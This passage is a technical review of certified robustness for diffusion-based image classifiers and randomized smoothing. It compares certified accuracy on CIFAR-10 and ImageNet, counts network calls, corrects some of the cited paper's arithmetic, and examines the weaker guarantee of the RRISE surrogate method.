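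The scoring method for noisy images matters more. Denoising an image and then classifying it with the plain diffusion classifier certifies 68.8% of images at a radius of 0.25, well below APNDC. But this combination beats EPNDC at radii of 0.75 and 1.0, so the exact ELBO alone isn't enough.

The small number of noisy copies puts APNDC at a disadvantage at larger radii. To certify a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.25, the winning label's provable share of the votes must be at least 99.87%. With 10,000 copies, that allows only three votes for other labels, compared with about 100 for the 100,000 copies that earlier work used. APNDC stayed within the three-vote limit for 279 of the 512 images.

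Chen and colleagues recommend the plain diffusion classifier for practical use, but the radii in the table apply only to the vote, not to that classifier.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used 64 by 64 pixel images because they lacked a class-conditional diffusion model for larger ones. They drew 1,000 noisy copies per image, while the other methods used 10,000.

| Method | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 |
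|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with consistency training | 36.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| One-step denoising, ordinary classifier | 37.5% | 30.7% | 24.6% | not reported |
| DensePure | 35.4% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 18.6% |
| APNDC | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

APNDC's accuracy without an attack was 54.4% for the model in the first two columns and 43.5% for the one in the last two.

The other methods score far below their published results here because Chen and colleagues retrained or adapted them for small images and gave them no extra data. This makes the comparison fairer to APNDC, but someone choosing a method today could use a large pretrained classifier on full-size photographs.

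Radii at different image sizes also can't be compared directly. If a system shrinks a 256 by 256 image by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, any alteration becomes at most a quarter as large, so a certified radius of 0.5 on the small image covers a radius of 2.0 on the original. By this conversion, APNDC certifies 38.3% at a full-size radius of 2.0, not far below DensePure's 42.2%. At a full-size radius of 0.5, APNDC's certified accuracy can't exceed its ordinary accuracy of 54.4%, while Carlini and colleagues certified 71%.

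### The number of network calls

APNDC scores every noisy copy at each selected noise level and under each class. For CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies, 100 noise levels and 10 classes, this takes 10 million network calls per image. The paper's main text gives the same formula but states the total as 100 million.

Its figure of 400 million for DensePure also seems ten times too high. The appendix counts 40 × 10 × 10,000 calls for DensePure on ImageNet, which is 4 million. With 100,000 copies, the usual number for CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 40 million. The claim that APNDC needs a quarter of DensePure's calls still holds. The appendix's figure of 100 million calls for APNDC on ImageNet is correct for 1,000 copies, 100 noise levels and 1,000 classes.

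The comparison with DensePure applies only to the version with 100 noise levels. The main results of 82.2%, 70.7%, 54.5% and 38.2% used 1,000 levels, which required 100 million calls per image, 2.5 times as many as DensePure.

| Method | Separate classifier | Diffusion model calls per noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | ordinary, pretrained | 1 |
| DiffSmooth | trained on noisy images | 1 |
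| Multi-scale smoothing | ordinary, pretrained | 1 for each noise level tried |
| DensePure | ordinary, pretrained | 400 |
| APNDC on CIFAR-10, 100 levels | none | 1,001 |
| APNDC on CIFAR-10, 1,000 levels | none | 10,001 |

The number of calls grows with the number of classes. A similar classifier for the 40 classes of ModelNet40 would need 40 million calls per point cloud, plus a diffusion model that can generate point clouds of each class.

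Chen and colleagues use two shortcuts. One is to give every class the same noisy image at each noise level. Some noisy images are harder to restore than others whatever the class, and sharing the noise cancels most of this variation when the scores are compared. Suppose the true errors for two classes differ by 0.002 and each measured error has a standard deviation of 0.005. With separate noise, reducing the standard deviation of the measured difference to 0.001 takes 50 measurements per class. If sharing the noise gives the two errors a correlation of 0.98, one measurement per class is enough.

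With shared noise, accuracy held up with as few as eight noise levels. Certified accuracy is more sensitive to the number of levels. In the table above, it fell by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points when the number went from 1,000 to 100. Sharing the noise across levels as well didn't help.

The other shortcut, sift-and-refine, avoids scoring every class in full:

1. Score all the classes at one noise level.
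2. Drop every class whose error exceeds the lowest one by more than a threshold.
3. Repeat with the remaining classes at a few more noise levels.
4. Score the survivors at the full set of levels and choose the best.

If the sifting drops the right class, the vote loses one correct label, but the certificate remains valid because the sifting is part of the base classifier.

On ImageNet, sift-and-refine cut the time per image on one graphics card from about 35 days to about 28 hours, a factor of 30. Using 100 noise levels instead of 1,000 cuts it by another factor of 10, for a total of 300. The paper claims a factor of 1,000, which these figures don't support.

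Chen and colleagues estimate that DensePure takes about 300,000 seconds (83 hours) per ImageNet image, which is consistent with the denoising speed that Zhang and colleagues measured. The comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues gives a much lower figure of 36.5 minutes, probably because it used far fewer denoising runs. One-step denoising takes less than ten minutes with 10,000 noisy copies.

Prediction can use fewer noisy copies than certification but is still slow. With 100 noise levels, a vote over 100 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 100,000 model calls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits practical use and say the benefits are mainly theoretical.

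### Predicting the radius without sampling

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, move the sampling to a preparation stage. They train a network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the unaltered image:

1. Run the base classifier on many noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base classifier to predict these shares from the clean image.
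3. On a separate set of M calibration images, calculate by how much the surrogate's top share exceeds a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true share of the same class.
4. Sort these differences and choose a correction δ that is at least as large as nearly all of them.
5. For a new image, subtract δ from the surrogate's top share q. If the result is above one half, report the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

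Each new image then takes a single network call. Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. After about 100,000 images, the computation saved exceeds the computation used for preparation.

They tested ordinary image classifiers, but the reduction in computation could be much larger for a diffusion classifier. However, classifying even 100 noisy copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images using APNDC at 100 noise levels would take 5 billion calls, the same number as 500 full certificates. Calibration on 2,000 images with 10,000 copies each would add as many calls as 2,000 more certificates. The surrogate would also need a new design, because a diffusion classifier doesn't produce its class scores in a single call.

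RRISE's guarantee is weaker than an ordinary smoothing certificate's. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a wrong certificate to α for each image, even one chosen by an attacker. RRISE limits it to β + γ, where β is the error allowed for the Clopper-Pearson bounds and γ is the share of images for which the correction may be too small. This limit holds only on average over new images from the same source as the calibration images, so some kinds of image could fail much more often. A small γ also requires many calibration images, at least 1,999 for γ = 0.0005.

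The average includes images that receive no certificate. If β + γ is 5% and only half of the images receive a positive radius, up to 10% of the certificates could be wrong.

A positive radius means that the smoothed classifier gives the same label throughout the ball around the original image, and that the surrogate agrees with it at the centre. The surrogate may still give a different label to an altered image inside the ball. If a deployed system returns the surrogate's label, an attacker who submits an altered image is attacking an ordinary neural network. The calibration doesn't cover that image either, because the attacker chose it. RRISE can therefore quickly estimate how robust a smoothed classifier is on unaltered images, but a system that has to withstand attacks still needs to run the vote.
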